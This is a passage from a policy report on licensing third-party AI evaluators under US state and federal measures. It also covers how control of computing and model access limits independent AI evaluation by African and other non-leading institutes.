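| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 and still a bill in October | Would license evaluators of very large frontier developers |

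All four measures license, designate or register evaluators. Neither Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the measures nor the official summary of SB 813 describes public money for the tests themselves. An approved evaluator will still need a customer, a grant or a fund to pay for its work.

California's governor signed SB 813 into law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to consult working groups about standards and procedures and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Designated evaluators must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

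An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), two members would have come from businesses that build or use AI, and one each from academia, civil society and workers' representatives. The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose, would have taken the other two seats. The commission would have written one standard for complying with state law and a stricter one for safety beyond that. Legislators dropped the commission before passing the bill. The agency can still invite the same groups to join its working groups, but they are no longer guaranteed votes.

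The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed the July version. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says the organisation takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers. That removes one possible conflict of interest, but philanthropists who fund a campaign for licensed evaluators also have views on how AI should be governed.

AB 1405 covers a broader group of auditors and sets standards for their independence, as MLex (2026) reported. But the Assembly committee noted in July that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Unless the state has added one since, the register will mainly cover audits that companies choose to commission. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysed a version in 2025 that would have charged auditors a fee to enrol. Such a fee can pay for running the register but adds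 to an evaluator's costs.

In Connecticut, the Department of Consumer Protection will choose evaluators to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. That gives companies a reason to join the voluntary scheme, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

The FRONTIER AI Act would create the most demand for evaluators, because the largest developers would need an assessment every six months. It would also ask CAISI to write evaluation methods and standards, for which CAISI would need more staff.

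Licensing can shut out small evaluators if each one needs expensive security and a compliance department. Kalkar and colleagues propose lighter paperwork for smaller firms and licenses that cover only particular kinds of work. A group that knows how schools use AI tutors could then qualify to test those tutors without needing the skills to test hacking tools. Several small groups could also apply together, with one of them accountable for the result.

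### Who is left out?

A licence is of little use to an evaluator who cannot get computing power or access to a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined this problem in Africa. They searched academic databases, policy reports and software repositories for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Of more than 200 sources, they assessed 47 in detail and selected 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified each project using public documents, then settled their disagreements.

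Their framework has four parts:

- **Power** covers who chooses the harms, tasks and scoring, and who controls the computing, data, funding and access to models.
- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator may use those resources, including how long they last.
- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose, run, publish and repeat a test without needing someone else's approval.

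The framework is useful because it separates design from control of resources. A team can write an excellent test and still be unable to run it.

| Who held power | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| Africans led the design but did not control resources for running models | 5 | Partial in three, limited to written analysis in two |
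| Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the resources | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

The Uhura project depended on outside resources. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English tests into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the project's co-authors worked at the company. The team published its results, but a provider could have stopped the work by withdrawing access.

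Another project, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources of money, computing and model access. AfroBench covered 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark, but adapted many of its tasks from English. A low score on such a task may mean that the model handles the language poorly or that the task did not translate well.

All twelve projects depended on time-limited resources. Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes supplying them renewed long-term access automatically. A team that wants to test each new model may therefore have to keep reapplying, sometimes to the company that built the model. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what recipients may publish.

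Computing was not always the main obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona used one standard graphics card to test an ultrasound model on scans from 120 patients in five African countries. African hospitals collected the scans, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. By contrast, universities in South Africa ran the SAfriSenti project with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. They had no dedicated funding, but they collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and kept control of the work.

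Adan and colleagues found that independence depends on control of resources, but they acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also classed Uganda's Sunbird AI as controlling its own resources, although a grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for its computing. A foundation is less likely than a developer to object to a bad score, but the work could still end when the grant does. If grants counted as outside control, only SAfriSenti would have controlled both its design and its resources.

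Adan and colleagues also checked whether the same division appears outside Africa by looking at three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. Singapore and Britain took leading roles and ran models in all three. Kenya, the only African member, annotated answers in Kiswahili for the second test and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

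In the third test, AI models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judging model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers could notice bad scores in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring tools for the fraud tests. India had no institute in the network to notice bad scores in Telugu or Hindi.

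### What would seats, subsidies or regional centres change?

Reserved seats would give excluded groups a say in which risks a test covers. Kenya's fraud tasks show that this can change a test's content, even when another country runs and scores it. But a region with two of fifteen votes could lose every decision. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant instead lead the work on at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring. Results would be harder to compare if every region scored answers differently, so the programme would also need a common set of tasks.

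Subsidised access would help teams that can already design a test but cannot afford to run it. In a hypothetical scheme, giving 20 teams $50,000 each per year for computing and model use would cost $1 million a year, or about 1% of AISI's ordinary annual budget. The funding should last several years and come from someone other than the developer being tested. The subsidy would not give these teams access to unreleased models.

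A regional centre could keep testing after individual projects end. None of the twelve projects documented having a permanent evaluation team, dedicated computing and a multi-year mandate all together. Kenya's AI Safety Institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing of its own. Giving it computing would probably be quicker than founding a new centre, and the institute could share the equipment with evaluators in neighbouring countries.

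The centre would also need power over the design of its tests. In the third joint test, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity evaluations but had no recorded role in designing them. An African centre in that position would have computers and staff, but others would still decide what it tested.

With more centres, private test items could also leak from more places. If each of five sites had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). A regional centre could limit this risk by writing private items in local languages and running them itself, so no other site needed a copy.
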